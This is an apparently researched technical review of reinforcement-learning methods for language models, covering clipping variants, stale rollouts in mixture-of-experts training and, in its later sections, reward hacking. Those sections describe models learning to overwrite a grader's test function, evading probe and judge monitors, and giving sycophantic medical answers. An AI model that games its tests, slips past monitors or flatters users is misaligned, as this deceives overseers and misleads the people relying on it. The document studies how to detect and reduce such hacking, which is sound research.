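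The base models hit the clipping limits on only about 0.3% of tokens, so raising the upper limit could affect few tokens. In an aligned model, an upper limit of 0.2 mostly clipped words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. At 0.28, clipping shifted towards common words such as "is" and "the". DAPO's value of 0.28 was best for the aligned 8B model, but the 4B model kept improving up to 0.32, the highest value tested.

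The results for overlong filtering depend on why responses are too long. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many of the responses it removed were sound but unfinished, while at 20,000 most were repeating themselves. Models trained with the filter at 20,000 tokens wrote longer responses, but they don't seem to have learned to avoid penalties by running past the limit, since the share of cut-off responses with endless repetition fell.

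Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges advantages most when nearly all responses get the same reward, which causes trouble on easy problems. Liu and colleagues got more robust results by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This would also weaken the reinforcement of rare cheats. If half of all responses in a batch pass, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, and a cheat that is the only passing response in a group of eight gets an advantage of 1.75 instead of 2.65.

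This normalisation and the token-level loss alone beat both GRPO and the full DAPO method on the base models. All the models came from one family, and Liu and colleagues warn that models from other families may behave differently. They also removed many true-or-false problems, because models often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Some weaker models still received full reward when they gave a correct answer and then rambled until the program cut them off.

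A larger study separates techniques that speed up learning from those that raise its limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on runs with an 8B model. They fitted the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of computation $C$ to the curve

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

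where $R_0$ is the initial pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. How they averaged the loss, normalised the advantages and ordered the prompts mainly affected efficiency. Replacing DAPO's clipped loss with either of two newer ones raised the ceiling substantially. So did calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The pass rate comes from 1,000 held-out problems. It would expose memorised answers, but not a trick that fools the grader on every problem.

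### Gradients that clipping discards

CISPO, a newer loss, addresses a common criticism of update clipping: the tokens it ignores may be the ones that matter most. DeepSeek ran into this problem too. For the first RL stage of R1, it set $\varepsilon$ to 10, allowing ratios up to 11. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low value can remove the gradients of many tokens and degrade performance, while a high one may make training unstable. Under the assumptions of the table above, a rewarded token's probability could rise from 1% to over 50% in two batches with this setting. The lower limit would be −9, but ratios can't be negative, so clipping would not slow the fall in a penalised token's probability.

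Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, identify a problem at each limit. At the upper one, clipping cuts off unusual tokens at points where the model could take a new direction. At the lower one, it slows learning from mistakes, because the model has to make similar mistakes again in later batches before the update can finish correcting them. DAPO's higher limit only moves the first boundary. Their method, Gradient-Preserving Clipping Policy Optimization (GPPO), keeps some gradient on both sides. It multiplies each token's usual gradient, the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, by

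$$F = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} \text{ and } \hat{A} < 0 \\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}} & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}} \text{ and } \hat{A} > 0 \\ \rho & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary clipping sets $F$ to zero in the first two cases. For a rewarded token with a ratio of 1.5, GPPO sets $F$ to 1.28, slightly below the unclipped value of 1.5. For a penalised token with a ratio of 0.5, it sets $F$ to 0.8, above the unclipped value of 0.5. GPPO therefore keeps reducing the probability of tokens that have already become much less likely. Yu and colleagues left the lower limit unchanged to avoid something close to this. CISPO caps the ratio and uses the result as a fixed weight, whatever the sign of the advantage.

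In training runs on mathematics, GPPO and CISPO both beat DAPO's higher clipping limit on AIME 2024. GPPO did best there and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and all three methods trained stably. Su and colleagues show these results as training curves but don't show how much they vary across random seeds, so GPPO's lead over CISPO is less certain than the lead both have over DAPO's clipping.

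By the same reasoning, GPPO would let the policy learn a successful cheat somewhat sooner than clipping does, and would help it unlearn a cheat that fails. To prevent hacking, Su and colleagues instead discarded coding problems with fewer than 16 test cases, since wrong programs pass short test suites more easily. They also trained the model to imitate its own correct rollouts, which they believed would reduce hacking by keeping its outputs reasonable. At the best weight, this imitation raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.4% on AIME 2024 and from 68.0% to 70.4% on AIME 2025. They didn't measure hacking, and imitating "correct" rollouts would reinforce any cheat that passes the tests.

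*Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) also criticizes clipping for discarding the signal from tokens beyond the limits. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that tighter clipping suppressed more of the tokens that had drifted furthest but didn't make training more stable, either for a Qwen model with GRPO or for a Gemma model with DAPO. Clipping has another purpose when the rollouts come from an older version of the policy, as the next section explains.

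### What later recipes kept

Developers have mostly adopted only parts of DAPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, keeps nearly all of it but leaves out the standard deviation. Its developers found that removing the KL penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Fisher-R1* (2026) uses DAPO to train agents that run statistical tests. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) combines DAPO's clipping and loss with a KL penalty.

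| Recipe | Clipping | Unanimous groups | Loss averaged over | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | CISPO | Removes them | Prompts | None |
| *Olmo 3* | Higher upper limit | Replaces them | Tokens | None |
| *Fisher-R1* | Higher upper limit | Replaces them | Tokens | None |
| *Mind the Domain Gap* | 0.2 and 0.3 | Keeps them | Tokens | 0.01 |

Later work keeps the higher upper limit more often than any other part of DAPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, also uses it, together with a form of overlong filtering. The model's developers dropped the KL penalty because their two GPUs didn't have enough memory for a reference model. For mathematics, *What Broke & Why* recommends adopting only dynamic sampling from DAPO, provided the developer has enough compute for the extra generation.

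Whether to use a KL penalty may depend on how hard the problems are. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) kept the KL penalty and an entropy term for easy problems. On hard problems, where correct responses were rare, these terms made entropy explode. Excluding unanimous groups from both terms reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it, and training was most stable without either term.

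## Training on stale samples: the Qwen team's stability experiments

In a large training run, the policy being updated is rarely the exact policy that generated the rollouts. It may be several updates ahead, and the training software may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that generated the text. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team explain why both differences need to stay small and test ways of keeping training stable. They did not test for reward hacking.

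### Why rollouts go stale

A model writes a response one token at a time, so a long response takes a long time however many GPUs are available. More GPUs can generate more responses at once, but the batch isn't complete until the slowest response ends. Response times vary widely in agent tasks, where the model also runs programs and waits for their output. When Reflection trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, the median rollout (one complete attempt at a task) took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In roughly one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. Waiting for every rollout would have left the training GPUs idle for much of the run. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another agent model, gives the same reason for not waiting.

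One remedy is to generate a large batch of responses, split it into mini-batches, and update the policy once on each. With eight times as many GPUs, generating 8,192 responses takes about as long as generating 1,024 and provides enough for eight updates. By the eighth update, however, the policy is seven updates ahead of the version that generated the responses. This method reduces waiting time but not GPU-hours, because each update still uses 1,024 newly generated responses.

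The other remedy is asynchronous training, in which some GPUs generate rollouts while others update the policy. Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training in most of their runs. For Beam, Reflection assigned up to 8,576 GPUs to generation and 1,920 to training. In both systems, the generators receive new weights after each update and continue their unfinished responses, so parts of the same response may come from different versions of the policy. Khatri and colleagues made the trainers pause if they got too many updates ahead, and a limit of eight worked best. This set-up reached a similar final pass rate to splitting batches with much less computation, because fewer GPUs were idle.

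A finished rollout can also become stale while it waits to be used in training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag during waiting.

### Two gaps, and why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

Training is on-policy if the policy being updated also wrote the rollouts, and off-policy if another version wrote them. Generation and training usually run on different software, called the inference engine and the training engine. Zheng and colleagues write $\mu$ for the policy's probabilities in the inference engine and $\pi$ for its probabilities in the training engine. The importance ratio of a token $y_t$ then has two factors:

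$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

The formula leaves out the preceding text, on which every probability depends. The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ measures the mismatch between the engines when both use the same old weights. Each engine is optimised for its own job, so they do the same calculation differently and make different rounding errors. Inference engines also often use settings that favour speed over consistency, so the same input can give slightly different outputs each time. The factor $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures staleness, which is how much the policy has changed since it generated the token.

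Both gaps cause more trouble in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Beam, for example, uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token. A rounding error usually changes a probability only slightly in an ordinary (dense) model, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can make the router pick a different expert, so that different parameters process the token.

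An update to the weights can also change which experts the router chooses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues measured this on a 48-layer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). After each update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response were different. The importance ratios of individual tokens fluctuated so much that GRPO training did not converge properly.

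### When a token-level update follows the reward

The grader rewards a whole response, but GRPO and similar methods correct each token separately. An exact correction for off-policy data would weight the whole response by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L}(1+\delta_t),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\delta_t$ is the amount by which the $t$-th token's ratio differs from 1. A product of thousands of ratios varies too wildly to give a usable gradient. Zheng and colleagues show when separate corrections can replace it. If every $\delta_t$ is small, the terms that multiply two or more of them together are negligible, which leaves

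$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{L}\delta_t.$$

The gradient of the right-hand side is the sum of the gradients of the token ratios, and multiplying it by the reward gives the gradient of the token-level objective. Improving that objective therefore improves the expected reward of whole responses, as long as the approximation holds. The table shows how quickly the approximation becomes inaccurate when all the ratios differ from 1 in the same direction.

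| Tokens | Ratio of each token | Exact product | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.72 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 32,768 | 1.0001 | 26.5 | 4.3 |

The last row uses the maximum response length in the Qwen team's main experiments. A gap that is harmless at a thousand tokens causes a large error at that length. In real rollouts some ratios are above 1 and others below, so the deviations partly cancel out.

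Even so, production runs can exceed the range where the approximation is accurate. In Beam's training, the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the policy being trained had a median of 0.00022 per token. This adds up to about 2.2 over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, which means the current policy typically gives the whole rollout about a ninth of the probability it had when it was generated. Beam's training still remained stable. Developers can therefore use the argument to identify which gaps to reduce, but not to find a threshold beyond which training fails.

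Three measures follow from it. Importance correction multiplies each token's gradient by its importance ratio, which includes the mismatch between the training and inference engines that the original GRPO ignores. Update clipping limits staleness by stopping the policy from moving too far on one batch. Routing replay, which is specific to mixture-of-experts models, records the experts the router picked and makes the training engine use them again.

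Zheng and colleagues compare two versions of replay. R2 records the experts that the old policy picks in the training engine, which reduces only the effect of staleness. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* introduced R3, which records the experts picked in the inference engine during generation, so it also reduces the mismatch between the two engines. Both versions introduce a bias because the current router might have picked other experts, in which case the update trains a slightly different model from the one that will be used. R2 avoids this bias in the first mini-batch, when the policy hasn't changed yet, but R3 doesn't.

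### What the Qwen team tested

The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the verified answer and 0 otherwise. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 responses to each. Each update used 1,024 responses and took five to six GPU-hours. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total.

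The Qwen team deliberately made the mismatch between generation and training large by generating text with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones. Their baseline algorithm, MiniRL, subtracts the group's average reward, corrects each token with an importance weight capped at 5, and clips updates based only on the staleness factor, with thresholds of 0.8 and 1.27.

In the on-policy experiments, each batch was used for a single update, so there was a mismatch between engines but no staleness.

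| On-policy variant | Result |
|---|---|
| MiniRL | Most stable, with the best scores |
| MiniRL, dividing by response length | Stable, with lower scores |
| MiniRL without importance correction | Rapid collapse, with a sharp drop in entropy |
| MiniRL with R3 | No gain in scores |

Importance correction was therefore necessary even without staleness. R3 reduced the mismatch, but without the correction it couldn't prevent the collapse. The researchers who introduced R3 had found that it helped in on-policy training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the results differed because those earlier tests ran for at most 180 steps and generated text at 16-bit precision.

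Next they split larger batches into two, four or eight mini-batches. Once the rollouts were stale, training needed both clipping and routing replay. With two or four mini-batches, leaving out either one made training collapse early and lowered its peak score. R2 worked better than R3 with two mini-batches, but with four or eight it did worse and couldn't keep training stable. Zheng and colleagues suspect that R3's bias outweighs its benefit when the rollouts are nearly fresh, but not when they are older.

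All the stabilised runs reached similar peak scores, whether on-policy or off-policy, so staleness didn't lower the final result when the researchers controlled it. In a separate experiment, they trained three versions of a smaller model, each to imitate responses from a different model. After long RL training, the three versions had comparable scores. The researchers concluded that developers should worry less about the initial imitation stage and more about RL.

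These results come from one family of models and one type of task, in a system that alternated between generation and training. *GAC* (2026) examines greater staleness. Using rollouts 16 updates old, its method, Gradient Alignment Control, trained an 8B model to an average accuracy of 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. Other off-policy methods scored four to five points lower. At 32 updates, plain GRPO collapsed completely.

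### Clipping whole responses or capping the weights

The 2025 paper that measured the changes in experts proposes a different solution, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). It replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response,

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/L},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If $s$ moves past a limit in the direction that the advantage favours, GSPO ignores the entire response. The limits in the experiments were 0.9997 and 1.0004. In the example where every token has a ratio of 1.001, ordinary clipping at 1.27 would keep every token, but GSPO would ignore the response if its advantage was positive. With ratios of 1.0001 it would keep it.

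GSPO ignored a share of tokens about a hundred times as large as GRPO's. It still scored higher for the same computation on the 30B model and, unlike the GRPO baseline, didn't need routing replay. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues explain that a change of experts may greatly alter the probabilities of individual tokens but hardly affects their average over a response.

The Qwen team's two papers differ on the token-level objective. The GSPO paper, from July 2025, calls it ill-posed because the reward belongs to the whole response. The December paper, by the same lead researcher, treats it as a sound approximation when both gaps are small and uses routing replay again. Its experiments don't include GSPO, so they don't show which approach is better. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO with and without its importance weights on a 30B Qwen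 model. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests GSPO's benefit comes from clipping whole responses.

The CISPO loss caps each token's importance weight but never discards a token. Zheng and colleagues expect this to be unstable because their off-policy runs without clipping collapsed. Those runs also capped the importance weight, at 5, so they closely resembled CISPO.

Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, trained stably with CISPO on rollouts up to eight updates old, for 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8B dense model and 50,000 on a mixture-of-experts model. Their recipe doesn't list routing replay. However, they calculated the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both engines, which reduces the mismatch between them, whereas the Qwen team had deliberately enlarged it. In the full recipe, this extra precision made little difference to the dense model but helped the mixture-of-experts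 model. Whether a run needs clipping and replay may therefore depend on how closely its two engines' outputs match.

### Predicting the result of a longer run

A stable method also lets researchers predict what more computation will achieve. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve described in the previous section to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The curve predicted a maximum pass rate of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, which researchers usually fit to earlier stages of training, predicted a pass rate of 1.0 from the same data. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the maximum.

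Unstable methods don't allow such forecasts. The initial baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were cut off for being too long. Early results can also mislead, since large batches were slower at first but reached a higher maximum. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while accuracy on held-out problems from the training set kept rising.

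*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the same curve and a simpler one that grows with the logarithm of computation. Both gave highly reliable predictions for mathematics at up to twice the computation used to fit them. Predictions for coding and planning varied more because training was noisier.

### How much staleness developers allow

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards any rollout more than one update old. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two mixture-of-experts models with 310 billion and about one trillion parameters, describes a looser limit.

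| Training run | Age of rollouts, in updates | Limit on the importance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| *Motif 3* | At most 1 | Keeps the weight between 0.2 and 5 |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 4 | Ignores tokens outside a range that starts at 0.2 to 5 |
| Beam | 5 on average | Not stated |
| Khatri and colleagues | At most 8 | Caps the weight from above |

Unlike MiMo-V2.6's rule, PPO's clip has no upper limit for tokens with a negative advantage. If such a token has become ten times as likely since it was generated, PPO multiplies its gradient by ten. This is rare with fresh rollouts but more likely with stale ones, so MiMo-V2.6's rule ignores tokens outside the range on either side. *GLM-5* describes a similar two-sided limit that uses the probabilities recorded during generation, so the system doesn't need to store every old version of the policy that wrote part of a response.

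*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a limit based on the share of recent tokens in a rollout. Under this limit, a long rollout can remain usable even if an old version of the policy generated its beginning.

Beam, MiMo-V2.6 and Cursor's coding model in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) all used routing replay. Reflection and Xiaomi also froze the router during RL. When Xiaomi let the router train on the larger model, the share of experts in one layer that received less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. Restoring the router's original weights rebalanced the load without changing benchmark scores.

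These measures narrow the gap between the two policies but don't close it. Right after a restart, when Beam's rollouts were fresh, the KL divergence was still 0.000087 per token, about 40% of the run's median.

### A stable run can still learn to cheat

The Qwen experiments show that importance correction, clipping and routing replay can prevent collapse, but not that they prevent reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues didn't count hacks, and their reward compared each answer with a verified one, which leaves few ways to cheat. Their derivation also holds for any reward, including a flawed one, so if a cheat passes the grader, a more accurate gradient reinforces it more reliably.

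Stability can make reward hacking more likely, because a run that doesn't collapse can continue past the point where true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed such a decline when they trained policies for a long time against a learned reward. Different imitation stages also led to similar final scores, so if the grader has a loophole that the policy can find during RL, removing examples of cheating from the imitation data might only delay the hack. Nobody in these studies tested that possibility.

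Large batches have a similar effect. Suppose the policy cheats successfully in one in 10,000 rollouts. A batch of 768 rollouts, the usual size in Khatri and colleagues' study, has a 7% chance of containing a cheat. MiMo-V2.6 was trained on about 25,000 rollouts per step, and a batch of that size has a 92% chance. Each cheat counts for less in the larger batch, so the average push towards cheating is the same, but it varies much less from batch to batch.

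Reward hacking may not produce the usual signs of instability. A policy can learn a cheat gradually while its reward rises, entropy stays smooth, and the gap between the training and inference engines stays small. Some hacks do leave traces. Ackermann and colleagues saw gradients grow when a policy began to exploit a judge. A healthy reward can also hide a decline in accuracy. In *Router Drift Control* (2026), R3 prevented the reward from collapsing during asynchronous training, but accuracy on held-out problems still fell late in the run, though not necessarily because of hacking.

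Asynchronous training could also favour cheats directly. Beam's system discards rollouts that miss a deadline, so a cheat that takes minutes is more likely to be used in the update than an honest solution that takes hours. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* warns of a related bias at the start of a run, when short rollouts finish first and the policy may learn a false connection between length and reward. Neither report measures whether these biases increase hacking.

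Reflection and Xiaomi both checked for hacking separately from their stability measures. For Beam's software and terminal tasks, a language model checked the final code of every rollout that had passed its tests for hacks. If it found one, the rollout received no credit for correctness. The developers updated the judge's instructions as new hacks appeared, and removed tasks where they had seen hacking. They also monitored the policy's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but didn't use it in the reward.

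Beam's developers trained a second model for conversation, using a language model's preferences as the reward. Under their first recipe, the conversational model's score in held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. Under the final recipe, the score rose throughout training. The developers had found that pairwise verdicts worked better than separate scores, and they penalized long answers because the reward model preferred them.

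Before the RL run, Xiaomi had an agent search the coding environments for ways to cheat. Some environments still contained traces of the solution, and in others the model could download a newer version of the program with the bug already fixed. The developers closed these routes and repeated the search until the agent found no more. During training, they audited rollouts and, for most coding tasks, used another agent to compare the attempts. Confirmed hacks received a reward of zero before the group's advantages were calculated.

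The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% for both models, but 2% of a batch is about 500 rollouts. This share also excludes hacks the agent missed. When the agent's output was unusable, the program kept the original advantages, so a hack that had passed the tests would have kept its full reward.

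## Overwritable tests: discarding, penalising or permitting detected hacks

Xiaomi's developers gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Developers can also discard rollouts that a monitor flags, or subtract a penalty from their reward. Alternatively, they can tell the model during training that the hack is allowed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared discarding, penalising and permitting hacks when training a small model on tasks with a known loophole.

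### A test function the model can replace

They trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. The grading program defines a function, `run_tests()`, that contains the test cases. It then runs the model's code and calls `run_tests()`. If the model's code also defines `run_tests()`, the new definition replaces the original and the grader runs the model's tests instead of its own. The prompt includes the function's name but does not mention that the model can replace it.

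A correct answer earned a reward of 3.0 and correct formatting another 0.5. The researchers trained with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They counted an answer as a hack only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. They counted a run as failed if hacks outnumbered correct solutions at any step.

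Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, which works out to about one attempt every four or five training steps. These rare attempts were enough for hacking to take over within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without a safeguard. The trained models hacked the tests in 79% of their answers to held-out problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the test function. Some replacements checked nothing, and others printed results without comparing them with the right answers.

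The researchers also tried prompts that explained more, with one run for each. When they explained in the prompt that `run_tests()` raises an error if a test fails, the hacking rate was about 21%. Some of the 79% may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the function's purpose, but the model still learned to hack with the clearer prompt.

### Penalties stopped more hacking than screening

The penalty was 3.0, the same as the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged hack received only the 0.5 formatting reward. Screening removed flagged rollouts before the program calculated the advantages.

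The researchers tried five monitors. One used perfect labels from the real tests, and two used the same labels with 10% or 30% of them flipped at random. The fourth was a probe of the model's activations, trained on examples of hacking. The fifth was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose instructions listed replacing the test function as an example of hacking.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
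|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% hacking, no failed runs | 1 of 3 runs failed |
| Judge | About 50% | Some protection | 2 of 3 runs failed |

With the 90% accurate labels, the penalty runs averaged 15% hacking because one of the three failed. Across all five monitors, the final hacking rate was above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Most runs either avoided hacking or ended with a rate of 40% to 60%, so an average over three seeds can hide a complete failure.

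With perfect labels, both methods made the model better at coding than ordinary training in an environment without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the model may try similar tricks even where no loophole exists, or that hacking is associated with poor reasoning. Their significance test compared scores on individual problems, not separate training runs, so chance variation between random seeds could also explain the difference.

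Less accurate monitors hurt coding performance. The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy was low, so it must also have flagged many honest answers. When sound code is flagged by mistake, a penalty makes the model less likely to write such code, while screening only wastes the rollout. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This difference is sizeable because the model solved only about 12% of the test problems before training.

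A run without a monitor took about 12 GPU-hours. Runs that recorded activations for the probe took about 17.5, although the researchers think they could reduce this by running the probe while the model generates its answers. The Manifund funding page *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions* lists a total cost of $7,909 for the experiments, including $884 for the judge.

### When a penalty is too small

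Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the monitor detects a share $q$ of hacks, and a penalty $P$ is subtracted from the reward of each detected hack. The average reward for a hack is then $1 - qP$, and training still reinforces hacking if this is higher than the average over all answers. With $q = 0.9$ and $P = 1$, the average reward for a hack is 0.1, so training makes hacking more likely on hard problems where the average over all answers is 0.05.

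This happened in the failed run with 90% accurate labels. A detected hack earned 0.5 and an undetected one 3.5, so the average was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

Most incorrect honest answers earned only 0.5. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1.

For example, suppose 16 rollouts for a problem consist of ten hacks and six honest failures, and the monitor catches nine of the hacks. The table shows the advantages under GRPO.

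| Penalty | Missed hack | Each caught hack | Each honest failure | Average over the ten hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.15 |
| 4.0 | +3.40 | −0.63 | +0.38 | −0.23 |

With the smaller penalty, a caught hack scores no lower than an honest failure, so the missed hack determines the direction of the update. With the larger penalty, the nine caught hacks outweigh the missed one, and honest attempts become more likely even though they all failed.

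False alarms make the required penalty larger. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of honest attempts and the model solves a problem honestly with probability $s$, an honest attempt earns $s - fP$ on average. Hacking pays better when

$$s < 1 - (q - f)P.$$

For the 90% accurate labels, $q - f$ is 0.8. With $P = 1$, hacking therefore earns more reward on average than honest work on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. For the 70% accurate labels, the threshold rises to 60%. If a monitor flags hacks and honest work equally often, no penalty helps. The condition describes the average incentive but doesn't predict how soon a model will find the hack. None of the three runs that combined the 70% accurate labels with a penalty ended with more than 20% hacking, although the average incentive favoured hacking in those runs.

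In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the researchers returned to this environment with ten seeds and 400 steps. By the time hacking usually began, the model solved about 35% of the problems, and they estimate that an honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25, more than the 0.8 for a hack with a 90% accurate monitor. But GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, so hacking can still be reinforced on problems the model almost never solves.

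Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. On the standard training problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, six of ten did. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average, and doubling the length of the runs on the easier set changed little. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes a related pattern in models that can rewrite the grader's code. The models first fail at the hack and go back to solving problems honestly, then return to hacking if honest rewards stay scarce. Training on easy problems first differs from training on an easier set throughout, because the hard problems still come later. In the *SimHack* experiments, that order led to earlier hacking than many alternatives.

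A penalty for detected hacks can be too weak or too harsh. Wong and colleagues found that a penalty of half the correctness reward did not reduce hacking at all. They then doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so that even mildly suspicious answers lost reward. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote trivial code, such as a line that prints "Hello, world!" An honest attempt that failed and was flagged earned a negative reward, so a worthless answer that the probe did not flag could score higher.

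### How screening lets hacks through

Screening avoids the risk of setting a penalty too low, but it does not make the model less likely to repeat a hack that was caught. A missed hack still earns the full reward. If the monitor catches a share $q$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest solutions, screening reduces the average reinforcement of hacks to $1 - q$ of what it would have been, and that of honest solutions to $1 - f$. A good monitor therefore gives honest solutions an advantage, but a few missed hacks can still make hacking more common.

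The problem gets worse as hacking becomes common, because screening leaves fewer rollouts in each update. Suppose 200 of 256 rollouts are hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That leaves 20 hacks and about 53 honest attempts. If 10% of the honest attempts are correct, only about five succeed, so four-fifths of the successful rollouts in the update are hacks. In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half of the rollouts, and the hacks it missed soon dominated the updates.

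In the 2026 experiments, four of the ten runs with perfect labels failed even though screening removed every hack. They failed because an answer counted as a hack only if its code failed the real tests. An answer that solved the problem and also replaced `run_tests()` therefore kept its full reward, and GRPO reinforced all its tokens, including those that replaced the tests. The model came to write test functions more often, and on problems it could not solve, this produced hacks.

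In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, perfect screening left only 0.9% hacking. But there were only three runs, each half as long. If 40% of runs fail, all three would succeed about 22% of the time, so the earlier result could have been luck. A broader monitor that flags any answer replacing the test function, correct or not, would remove much of this problem but also discard some correct solutions.

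### Monitors that do not know the loophole

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained the probe on examples of the loophole and described the loophole in the judge's instructions, an advantage that a developer may not have. In 2026 they used a probe trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy, and gave the judge, Qwen3-235B, only a general description of reward hacking.

| Monitor in 2026 | Hacks caught before training | False alarms | Hacking pays below this honest success rate |
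|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |

With $P = 1$, the condition above suggests that hacking would be worthwhile on most of the hard problems (last column), and most runs with these monitors and a penalty did end in hacking. With the probe, the models finished slightly worse at coding than before training. The success of the 2025 probe therefore depended heavily on knowing what to look for.

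The detection rates also fell during training because the models learned to produce hacks that the monitors missed (see the next section). Random errors, like those in the flipped labels, do not give a model a pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy performed as well as or better than real monitors with similar or higher accuracy. Because models can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors, Wong and colleagues now recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe, although penalties had looked better in their earlier experiments. They also recommend lowering the monitor's threshold to catch more hacks, although this causes more false alarms.

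### Agreeing with the patient

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop version of the study, added an environment where the hack is sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model answers medical questions from an online forum, each ending with the patient's own suggested answer. One patient asks whether smoking strengthens the gums. Half of the suggestions are wrong. The model receives a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient.

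Sycophancy is an effective way to collect reward when the model cannot answer correctly, although the researchers call it suboptimal here because a correct answer earns more. Always agreeing with the patient would earn 1.0 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, or 0.75 on average, and the model initially answered only about 25% of the training questions correctly.

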